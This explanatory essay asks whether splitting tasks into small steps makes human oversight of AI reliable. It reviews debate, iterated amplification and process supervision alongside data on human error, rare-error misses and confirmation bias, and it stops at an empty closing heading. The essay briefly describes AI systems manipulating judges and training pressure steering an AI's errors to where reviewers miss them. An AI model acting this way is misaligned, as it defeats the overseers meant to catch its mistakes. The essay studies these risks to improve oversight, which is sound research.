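# Does breaking a task into small steps reduce the trust we must place in human judges?

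## What does the reply claim?

Developers train AI systems largely on human judgment. People grade a system's outputs, or say which of two they prefer, and training adjusts the system to produce more of what they favoured. A person whose judgments help train or check an AI system is its overseer. Human oversight works reasonably well as long as the overseer can tell good work from bad. It is harder for tasks such as designing a city's transit system or defending a large computer network, where no one person can take in enough of the result to grade it. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. Many of their proposals rely on decomposition, which means splitting a task or argument into smaller parts that people can do or judge separately.

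### The objection

Critics of these plans say that training on human judgment requires trustworthy people, and that people are not trustworthy in the way this requires. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay largely about one of the decomposition methods described below, accepts the second claim. People have biases. They may lack the knowledge a question requires, as when a malpractice claim involves both medicine and law, and some questions take more calculation than anyone can do in the time available. A system trained on their answers also learns their mistakes, and may learn no standard of truth other than human approval.

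In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgments enter at every stage of training, from choosing data to auditing finished systems, and that researchers have hardly examined how people make them. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), humans are fast becoming the weak link as AI outputs get longer and more complex.

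The damage a mistake does depends partly on whether it is random or systematic. A random error varies between judges or occasions, as when a tired reader misreads a figure that the next reader gets right. A systematic error is one most judges make on the same question, because they share a bias or lack the same knowledge. Repeating the question averages out random errors but not systematic ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* says that getting round a systematic error requires asking different questions. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), traces systematic error to limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, among other things. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues observe in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators also bring their biases to methods designed for scalable oversight.

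### A report as a tree

Suppose a town council has to decide whether a 200-page report supports its conclusion that a new bus line would cover its running costs. Few councillors will read all of it, and fewer could vouch for it. Decomposition replaces the large question with smaller ones:

- Does the report support its conclusion that the line would cover its running costs?
  - Does it show that fares would bring in about £3 million a year?
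    - Does the survey table give 6,000 trips a day?
    - Did the surveyors question people who live along the route?
    - Does 6,000 trips × 250 days × £2 come to £3 million?
  - Does it show that running the line would cost less than that?
    - Does the operator's quotation give £2.6 million a year?
    - Does the quotation include drivers' wages?

The questions form a tree, with the original question at the top as the root and the questions that nobody splits further as the leaves. The person who checks the multiplication needs neither the report nor an opinion about buses. This check is a local judgment, meaning a verdict on one step made without seeing the rest of the tree. People then combine the answers, working up the tree. One person uses the three answers about fares to decide whether the income figure stands, another does the same for costs, and the person at the root puts the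 two together.

### Three methods that use the tree

Iterated amplification builds such trees to train an AI on them. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) start with a human expert, H, and an untrained model, X. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion, which X answers. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, and then H writes an answer A to Q. The team of H and several copies of X is written Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X), and X is trained to predict the team's answer A directly from Q.

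At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions a person could answer without help, and X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones for X, and X learns those harder answers too. H and X together stay slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning to match them. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers, and does most of this in H's place. Once trained, X answers directly, without the tree of subquestions and possibly by a quite different route.

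The ideal limit of this process is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described it as a person who can put subquestions to copies of themselves, who can put subquestions to further copies, and so on. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a non-profit that studied how far thinking can be divided up, gives an example in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 very fast copies of yourself to help, each with 15 minutes of their own. If each copy also has 100 helpers, there are 10,100 assistants, and one more level brings the total to over a million. None of them works for more than 15 minutes or needs to know what the whole effort is about.

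Debate uses the tree differently. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems each propose an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The systems are trained to win this zero-sum game. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

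A counting problem shows how the game can work. Alice states how many prime numbers lie in some range and how many lie in each half of it, and the two smaller counts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and Bob points again. For a range of about a million numbers, about twenty rounds bring them down to a single number. The judge only has to check a few additions and whether that one number is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win.

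Irving and Christiano's paper generalises this using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to quick computations, ruling on one proposed answer with no opponent present, can handle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle every problem in PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the work takes exponentially long. The paper presents this result as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms.

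Process supervision, the simplest of the methods, trains on judgments of each step of a solution, while outcome supervision uses only a judgment of the final answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that reaches a regulatory verdict through 12 steps of legal reasoning. Outcome supervision supplies one label for the verdict, and process supervision supplies a label for each of the 12 steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) applied process supervision to written solutions. Human labelers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and in the later phase of the work they stopped at the first negative step. They had no worked solution to compare with, but their judgments were not purely local because they had the correct final answer, which helped them notice their own misunderstandings.

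The methods differ in how much of the tree people judge. In HCH, a person answers every question in the tree. Under process supervision, a person marks every step, or every step up to the first bad one. In debate, the two sides follow one path from the root to a single disputed leaf, and the judge doesn't see the other branches, so debate needs far fewer human verdicts than the other methods. As Barnes explained on AXRP, one debater can be thought of as holding the whole tree in mind while the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a sound leaf, that is evidence that the tree has no flaw, but only if the opponent searched well.

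A debate judge may also see more than one step at a time, because in the basic version the judge reads the whole exchange. Irving and colleagues consider a stricter case, in which the judge of a 100-statement debate can follow only three statements at once. Their theoretical result still holds, but they suspect that real people might make more mistakes when they can follow so little of the debate at once.

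### The reply

Proponents of decomposition can accept everything the critics say about people and still deny that it defeats their plans. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short public statement of the idea, lists two abilities that people need. They must be able to break a piece of a task into smaller components. For example, they might split "defend this network" into questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. They must also be able to do very small instances of the task, such as saying whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If people can do both, their judgments on small tasks can be combined into a training signal for large ones.

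The first of these demands is easier to meet than it may seem, because Christiano and colleagues do not need the division of labour to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one copy alone, the single copy can still learn from the team. They think the copies should be easier to organise than people, because copies have no careers or rival interests to manage and can work one after another when a task does not divide into parallel parts. Since human organisations often outperform individuals despite such difficulties, they expect well-coordinated copies to do so too.

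The debate proposal gives the boldest illustration of the judge's role. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, dispute a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice names the lemma where she says the first mistake occurs, Bob defends it, and they narrow the dispute to one inference from premises both accept. The judge can then see whether the conclusion follows, even if the judge doesn't know what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they leave it to experiments to determine whether people can really judge such debates.

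In its strongest form, the reply is that these plans never need a trustworthy judge of hard questions. They need people who can tell whether 6,000 × 250 × 2 makes 3 million, and a structure that combines many such judgments into an answer none of those people could have vouched for alone. The final answer could be wrong only if a person wrongly approved some step, and every step is small enough for a person to get right. Proponents present this as a hope. The 2018 experiments on iterated amplification used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human, so they could not show whether people can do what the method requires.

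### Five assumptions

Five assumptions must hold for us to conclude that overseers with ordinary human failings can supervise work too hard for them to judge. OpenAI stated the first two openly.

1. Hard tasks split into easy steps. If even one necessary branch ends in a question that stays hard, the overseer is back to making exactly the kind of judgment the objection is about. A wasteful split will do, but it has to reach all the way down.

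2. People judge easy steps reliably. Human verdicts enter the tree at the leaves, and there is nothing below the leaves to correct them. "Easy" has to mean something like "short" or "needing no special knowledge" here. If it meant "reliably judged", the assumption would be true by definition and would tell us nothing about actual people.

3. Remaining errors do not accumulate. Reliable people still make some mistakes, and a large tree contains a great many verdicts. Where the answer at the root depends on all of them, one wrong verdict can overturn it, so reliability at the leaves is no use unless it survives the journey upwards. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges as one remedy, which would help with random errors and not with systematic ones. Debate asks for a verdict on only one leaf, but the judge has to be right about whichever leaf the debaters reach.

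4. Small steps leave no room for manipulation. A low error rate on ordinary questions is little comfort if the AI under training can influence which questions people see, or how the answers are worded. No intention to deceive is necessary. Training pressure by itself, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Irving and colleagues also consider outright manipulation, in which a strong AI talks a person into something dangerous. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough, and so they want the debaters' statements kept short.

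5. Splitting and recombining need no further trust. Every leaf in the bus example could be answered correctly and the root still come out wrong, because nobody asked how many passengers hold free passes. If half of them do, the fares bring in £1.5 million and the line loses money. Putting answers together takes judgment too. In the transit example of Christiano and colleagues, the person at the root has to weigh usefulness against cost and risk, and the paper says plainly that this involves value judgments. Who makes these choices varies: the human expert and later perhaps the model in iterated amplification, the debaters in debate, and under process supervision usually the model that wrote the solution. If making them well takes a wise and well-informed overseer, the trust that decomposition saved at the leaves is still owed higher up the tree.

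## How often do people get simple judgments wrong?

The second assumption is that people judge easy steps reliably. Most adults can work out whether 6,000 × 250 × 2 makes 3 million, but it is less clear how often they will approve a wrong sum when it is their fortieth such question of the afternoon. Engineers, psychologists and medical researchers have measured error rates in tasks of about this size for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and their figures range from a few in 10,000 to well over half. Each figure also depends on how the researchers determined the right answer, since they can count only the errors that someone catches.

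### Reading, copying and looking things up

In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) estimate that an operator misreads a digital display once in 1,000 readings, a needle on a dial 3 times in 1,000 and a graph once in 100. Writing down a number of more than three digits adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. The estimates assume experienced staff and average working conditions. They rest partly on experiments and plant records and partly on engineers' judgment, so the margins are wide. The rate for the dial could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

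The handbook gives much higher error rates when nobody has pointed to the fault. An operator who walks round the plant without a checklist has an estimated 90% chance of missing a wrongly set valve if the valve has no indicator of its proper state. Decomposition has an advantage here because the judge of a leaf knows where to look.

A later draft report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, relies more on measurement. It collects error rates from simulator training, air traffic control, laboratory experiments and other sources. When nothing in the situation makes the work harder, the error rate is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for detecting a signal or carrying out a simple action, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for understanding a situation (in these data, mostly diagnosing a fault),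 and about 1 in 100 for making a decision, though the data on decisions are very limited. Many of these people were trained operators working in crews whose members check one another, so a lone judge would probably do worse. Most leaves require at least some understanding, so the middle range is a better guide than the lowest.

*Quality of Data Entry* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared three ways of entering the questionnaires of 200 hip patients into a computer: one typist, two typists, and a scanner. Wherever the results differed, the researchers checked the paper form twice. A single typist made 8 errors in 21,608 tick-box fields, or 0.04%. Double entry, in which two people type the same form and somebody resolves the differences, left one error. The single typist's error rate is low partly because every question had several boxes, most of which were empty. Per question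 answered, the rate was 0.17%.

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The error rate was 0.29% when data were typed in once (single entry) and 0.14% when they were typed in twice and compared (double entry). Medical record abstraction, in which someone reads through a patient's notes to find the values a study needs, had an error rate of 6.57%, more than twenty times that of single entry. Some of the pooled studies identified errors by checking against the original record, and others by checking against a second collection of the same information. Garza and colleagues also suspect that teams with embarrassing error rates tended not to publish them.

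Averages also hide large differences between workplaces. Four West African research sites used the same data system, and each entered over a million values. According to *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, the initial error rate was about 0.02% at the best site and 2.12% at the worst. Since error rates can differ a hundredfold on the same kind of task, it is risky to apply a single number for "human error" to the overseers of an AI system.

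### Misses and false alarms

Typists produce data, but the judge in a tree mostly approves or rejects what someone else has produced. The judge can make two kinds of error, which need separate rates. The miss rate is the share of bad steps that the judge approves, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good steps that the judge rejects.

People often miss errors when they check work. Swain and Guttmann estimate that someone checking a colleague's routine work overlooks 1 error in 10 with a written procedure and 1 in 5 without one. If the checker has to take their own measurements, the estimate falls to 1 in 100. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16% to 30% from studies of human inspection in other fields. Someone who misreads one dial in several hundred may therefore overlook one in ten of a colleague's misreadings.

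A single accuracy figure can hide how many errors a judge misses. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 steps, of which 10 are wrong. A judge who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time and catches none of the errors. A careful judge who catches 7 of the 10 and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct steps makes about 23 mistakes, which gives a lower accuracy of 97.7%. We can therefore conclude little from a report that people judge easy steps with 99% accuracy unless we know how many of the steps were wrong.

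### Labels and answer keys

Even a leaf as simple as labelling a picture, which takes a few seconds and no training, is sometimes done wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten datasets used to test AI models. An algorithm picked out doubtful labels, and five crowdworkers checked each one, or each one in a sample if there were too many to check. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The error rate averaged at least 3.3%. It was 0.15% for handwritten digits and 10.12% for quick drawings. Nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had passed, so the true rates may be higher.

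Some of these errors come more from the question than from the judge. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 2,916 of 50,000 labels failed the test, or 5.8%. Most of the crowdworkers chose the algorithm's proposed label instead in only 1,428 of those cases, and in 597 they thought both labels applied. Error rates also seem to depend on the number of categories. Two collections of small photographs had error rates of 0.54% with 10 categories and 5.85% with 100. People did not assign every label in the ten datasets, because some were collected automatically. Most importantly for decomposition, Northcutt and colleagues conclude that the mistakes are mostly systematic, as when people mistake a tiger for a cheetah, so repeating the judgment would not remove them.

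Errors should be less common in answer keys, because an expert writes the answers and a colleague usually reviews them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave AI models questions from four statistics exams and used their answers to check the keys to the 73 multiple-choice questions. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. It looked closely only at questions where at most one model agreed with the key, so it would have missed any wrong key that two or more models agreed with.

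Error rates are much higher for questions at the edge of an expert's knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 such questions, which specialists wrote to test AI models. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, then reviewed the whole exam using outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final round of human adjudication. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. In many cases the fault was an ambiguous question or a bad explanation, and "uncertain" often meant that the reviewers lacked the expertise to decide, so these figures don't show that three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

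These questions are hard, so they show what happens to assumption 2 if a branch of the tree stops splitting too early and leaves an expert with a hard question at the bottom. More encouragingly, *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that the organisers of a workshop asked contributors to write out a full solution to each question they submitted. In several cases, writing out the steps exposed a mistake that contributors had missed when they looked only at the result, and led to a corrected answer.

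### Agreement and accuracy

When researchers can't independently establish the right answer, they often report how often judges agree. Garza and colleagues warn that agreement can differ substantially from accuracy. At the West African sites, for example, two people typed each form and a supervisor resolved the mismatches. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* lists a final error rate of zero, but that figure counts only unresolved mismatches. If both typists read a smudged 7 as a 1, the comparison would have missed the error.

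High agreement can also mean there was little to disagree about. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how AI models cope with misleading text, had two annotators check each of 150 items against three criteria. Both annotators passed 149 of them. On the remaining item, one annotator reported a clear problem and the other saw none. They therefore agreed on 99.3% of the items but disagreed about the only problem either of them reported. Either one annotator missed a real problem or the other raised a false alarm.

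People agree much less often when they compare AI outputs, the kind of judgment developers have relied on most. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that its trained labelers agreed about 73% of the time on which of two outputs was better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if people chose at random.

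Agreement rates like these can be converted to accuracy under generous assumptions. Suppose each pair has one better output, every judge picks it with probability *p*, and judges err independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 73% then implies that each judge is right about 84% of the time, and 63% implies about 75%. The calculation fails if judges share a bias. For example, two people who always prefer the longer answer will always agree, even when the longer answer is worse. Comparisons of whole outputs also involve taste, which a well-made leaf should not, so these numbers illustrate the problem that decomposition is meant to solve but are weak evidence of how well it would work.

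### Rare errors are easier to miss

If an AI system is good, most of the steps a judge sees will be correct. But people are worse at finding things that are rarely there, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a tool in images of overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The images were no harder when tools were rare, but people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "no".

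Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), attributed the effect to haste. When their volunteers could take back an answer they had just given, the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that for harder targets, such as weapons in X-rays of luggage, a chance to correct the answer was not enough to remove the effect. The effect also appears among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added a set of mammograms to the routine work of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. In a session where half the cases showed cancer, the miss rate was 12%.

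All of these experiments involve searching pictures. A judge who reads one short inference has much less to search, so the effect may be weaker there, and the 30% figure may not apply. The direction of the effect is still a concern, because researchers usually test judges on a mixture with plenty of bad steps. Otherwise they would need thousands of judgments to measure the miss rate. Such tests will probably underestimate the miss rate for a system whose steps are 99% correct. This problem affects some oversight methods more than others. A person who labels every step of every solution sees long runs of good steps, whereas a debate judge sees only the step that an opponent has attacked, where an error should be much more common.

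### Finding the flaw in an argument

Of these tasks, the closest to a leaf comes from *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of solutions to hard questions in which specialists marked the mistakes. To see how well people do, the researchers asked other experts to judge some of the same material. In three of the datasets, these experts judged AI-written solutions sentence by sentence. To succeed on a flawed sentence, they had to say what was wrong with it, and an AI model compared their explanation with the original specialists'.

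One expert in Lojban, an artificial language with strict logical grammar, correctly explained 87% of the flawed sentences. For surgery, three clinicians voting together correctly explained 85%, and for American law the figure was 59%. About half of the Lojban and law sentences were flawed, as were nearly a quarter of the surgery sentences, so the flaws were not rare enough to be much harder to catch. The experts judged single sentences, as they would at a leaf, but they could also see the rest of the solution.

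Judging a whole solution was harder. On medical questions chosen to be difficult, a single clinician identified the error in only 34% of the flawed solutions. Expert programmers scored even lower, 26%, on arguments that reached the right verdict about a piece of code for the wrong reason. A correct conclusion apparently makes a bad step harder to see, which makes it difficult to reward good reasoning as well as good answers. The scores may be somewhat too low, because an expert who found a real flaw other than the official one would have failed, and the programmers often disagreed about what the flaw was.

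The difference between 34% for solutions and 59% to 87% for sentences is only weak evidence for decomposition, because the questions and the experts also differed. Even at 87%, experts failed to explain about one flaw in eight.

### Checking an answer that the AI has already given

Overseers will often know the AI's answer before they start. In their paper on confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues tested how this affects overseers. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest.

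In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. They suggested that the participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues began by going back to the transcripts. On questions that tested factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Participants did best when they sent no messages at all. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not in a second set of questions, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full.

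Answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest would account for much of the participants' success. A person and a model can do better together this way than either does alone, even if the person never catches the model in an error. The transcripts can't prove that participants did this, since people may also talk longer about harder questions. But if they did, we can learn little about oversight from their success, because the strategy stops working when the model knows more than the person about everything.

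A preliminary experiment with 192 people had similar results. Each answered four two-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three of them. Participants who just talked to the chatbot got 69% right, significantly less than the chatbot's 75%. Those who first read its arguments for both answers got 73%. According to the extended version of the paper, reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the chatbot and more accurate when it was wrong, but did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

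Participants in the main experiment had far more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban. Subject experts had verified the answers. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, without AI tools, they gave a final one. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

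GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, so anyone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%. Participants given GPT-4's research questions scored 73% and the others scored 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups spent about 16 hours per person on research, yet were no more accurate than if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer. The research questions partly explain the first group's score. Experts who looked at the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggested research questions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

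On those 12 questions, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after researching it. Their notes suggest that they looked for something that contradicted the answer, didn't find it, and took that as support. One wrote of seeing "no reasoning that pointed to Option B", when B was correct. A wrong answer about surgery can contain many true statements about surgery, and each one that a reader confirms makes the whole answer seem more reliable. The research still had some value, since people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

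The participants were laypeople judging entire specialist questions, and Recchia and colleagues say that the results may not hold where the checking is easier or the method of oversight is stronger. Nobody split the questions into steps, so the results don't directly test decomposition. Splitting might help with this bias, because a person who sees one step in isolation may not know which final answer it supports. But that protection is lost if the leaf question itself reads "the AI says this step is valid; is it?"

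### Which of these tasks resemble a leaf?

Leaves come in at least two kinds. Some ask a person to look something up, such as whether the survey table gives 6,000 trips a day. If the question says exactly where to look, the task is comparable to reading a display, where the error rate is well below 1%. If the person has to find the right table first, the task is closer to medical record abstraction, where the error rate is 6.6%. Other leaves ask whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Of the studies here, only the sentence-level tests in *FindTheFlaws* come close to measuring this, but they cover specialist subjects and give the judge the whole solution. Ought's experiments are a more direct test because people judged single steps of arguments without seeing the rest.

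| Task | How researchers fixed the truth | Rate | Resembles a leaf? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a digital display or a dial (Swain and Guttmann) | Estimated from experiments, records and judgment | 0.1% to 0.3% misread | Yes, if the leaf says where to look |
| Typing tick-box answers (Paulsen and colleagues) | Paper forms, wherever methods differed | 0.04% of fields wrong | Barely: copying only |
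| Finding values in medical records (Garza and colleagues) | Varied between studies | 6.57% wrong | Yes, if the judge must search |
| Checking a colleague's routine work (Swain and Guttmann) | Estimated | 10% to 20% of errors missed | Yes, for approving or rejecting a step |
| Labels in ten AI test sets (Northcutt and colleagues) | Votes of five crowdworkers on doubtful labels | 3.3% wrong on average, at least | Partly: short, but often ambiguous |
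| Keys to statistics exams (*Beyond Accuracy*) | Review of keys that AI models disputed | 2 of 73 wrong | Partly: short, but needs training |
| Questions in Humanity's Last Exam (Zhai and colleagues) | Experts, with AI cross-checks | 27% passed unchanged | No: hard by design |
| Choosing the better of two AI outputs (Ouyang and colleagues) | None: agreement only | Judges disagree on 27% | No: judges whole outputs |
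| Spotting a tool in a cluttered image (Wolfe and colleagues) | Researchers placed the tools | 7% missed when common, 30% when rare | Only in how rare the errors are |
| Explaining the flaw in a sentence (Recchia and colleagues, *FindTheFlaws*) | Specialists' annotations | 13% to 41% of flaws not identified | Closest, though judges saw the whole solution |
| Explaining the flaw in a medical solution (Recchia and colleagues, *FindTheFlaws*) | Several clinicians | 66% of flaws not identified | No: judges a whole solution |
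| Judging an AI's answer after online research (Recchia and colleagues) | Subject experts | 26% to 27% wrong | No: a whole specialist question |

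## What happened when people judged arguments one step at a time?

Ought arrived at its test of single steps after two earlier attempts to divide up hard problems, which help to explain its design.

### Relays and runaway trees

The first was a programming relay, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*. From September to November 2018, volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, which require both mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The 103 players spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Working alone, one of these players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the longest chain, of 41 players, a one-line bug was still there at the end because the program was so large that the bug was hard to find in ten minutes.

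One player recalled that some problems came with ten pages of notes, which could take the whole turn to read. Players made progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans draw no firm conclusion about decomposition, because the players were inexperienced and nobody ran a proper comparison with solo work. The players were also producing answers rather than judging them. Still, the bug shows that a tiny error can be hard to find.

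In 2019 Ought switched to having people judge answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review. The judge could read only 650 characters, too few to cover the review, but could question two experts who had read it all. One expert was honest and the other was trying to get a wrong answer accepted. Whenever the judge asked a question, the experts gave rival answers, and a new judge chose between those in the same way.

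Ought reported that it had not yet shown that judging arguments one step at a time works reliably. Even skilled participants made avoidable mistakes, so Ought wanted several people to answer each question. The trees of subquestions were also hard to finish. One ran for over two months, with 22 people working on 42 subquestions, and never produced an answer to the original question.

### Trees about film reviews

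In Ought's next experiment, published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, experts built the trees in advance. One expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and this verdict served as the right answer. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and supporting quotes from the review. A second expert picked quotes to undermine each step.

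The judges did not read the review. Some saw one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true, from 0% to 100%. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true.

Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0 the judge saw only the root claim. At depth 1 the judge also saw quotes for and against it. Depth 2 added subclaims between the root claim and the quotes, which gave about four steps per tree. Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 for which every step had at least four judgments. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones, and together they received 2,722 judgments.

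The researchers used a weakest-link rule, which accepts an argument only if every step passes. A step passed if a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates exceeded a chosen threshold. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails at a threshold of 50%. At a low percentile, the most doubtful judges decide the result, while at the 50th percentile, or median, the judges in the middle do.

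### The results depend on the pooling

When judges saw only the root claim and had to guess, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly, so they could not have been relying on what they already knew about the films. They did better with evidence, but how much better depends heavily on the two settings. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

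| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best fit) | 72nd | 59% | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 (best fit) | 30th | 69% | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 (best fit) | 1st | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The top three rows show the most favorable results. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each depth it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. At depth 2, the best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose these settings after seeing the data and had no new trees to test them on, which can make the results misleading. At depth 0, for example, judges had no evidence at all but scored 100% for precision, because the chosen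 settings accepted just two claims and both happened to be true.

Other settings did much worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, two in five accepted claims were false. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, no better than the best fit for judges who had seen no evidence.

The successful depth-2 settings in effect gave each judge a veto. With seven or eight judgments per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate. A tree received about 32 estimates on average, and it failed if almost any one of them was below 23%. This worked better than using the median because judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Estimates of the same step also varied widely, so one judge might still doubt a false step that most accepted.

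The judgments did contain some information. Using the 25th percentile, Ought found a step rated below 25% in nine of the trees for false claims and in only one of the trees for true claims. The experiment could not show that splitting an argument further makes the verdict better. Depth 1 and depth 2 differed by only about two trees, and some depth-2 judges had more text on which to base their ratings. Plans that rely on decomposition need deeper trees to do at least as well as shallow ones, because hard tasks will need far more than four steps.

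### How a false claim got through

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The first expert supported it with two quotes from Ebert's review, which called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Ebert was insulting immature people in their twenties, one of whom had finished college, but a judge who sees only these quotes will probably think of teenagers. The evidence of their ages was scattered through the review, and the second expert could not fit it into a 200-character rebuttal quote.

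Ought expresses the pattern in probabilities. If *S* is the false claim, *q* the quote and *t* the full text of the review, then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The claim is more than 60% likely given the quote alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. A judge who sees only the quote and answers "60%" is right, but the tree still gives the wrong answer, so more careful judges would not have solved the problem.

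In another case the judges did make a mistake. The root claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. These subclaims don't show that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the political statement in particular, and the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges could see the whole inference but missed the gap. The second expert had no way to point it out, because no quote from the review could state that the root claim didn't follow from the subclaims.

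With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, Ought counted nine false claims that got through, although its precision figure implies eight. In eight of the nine, judges overlooked that key evidence was missing, a problem that knowing where to look does little to solve. Overly complex steps also contributed to eight of the nine. In three cases, the researchers later decided that the root claim was not clearly false, so the error was partly in the official answer.

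### Why true claims failed

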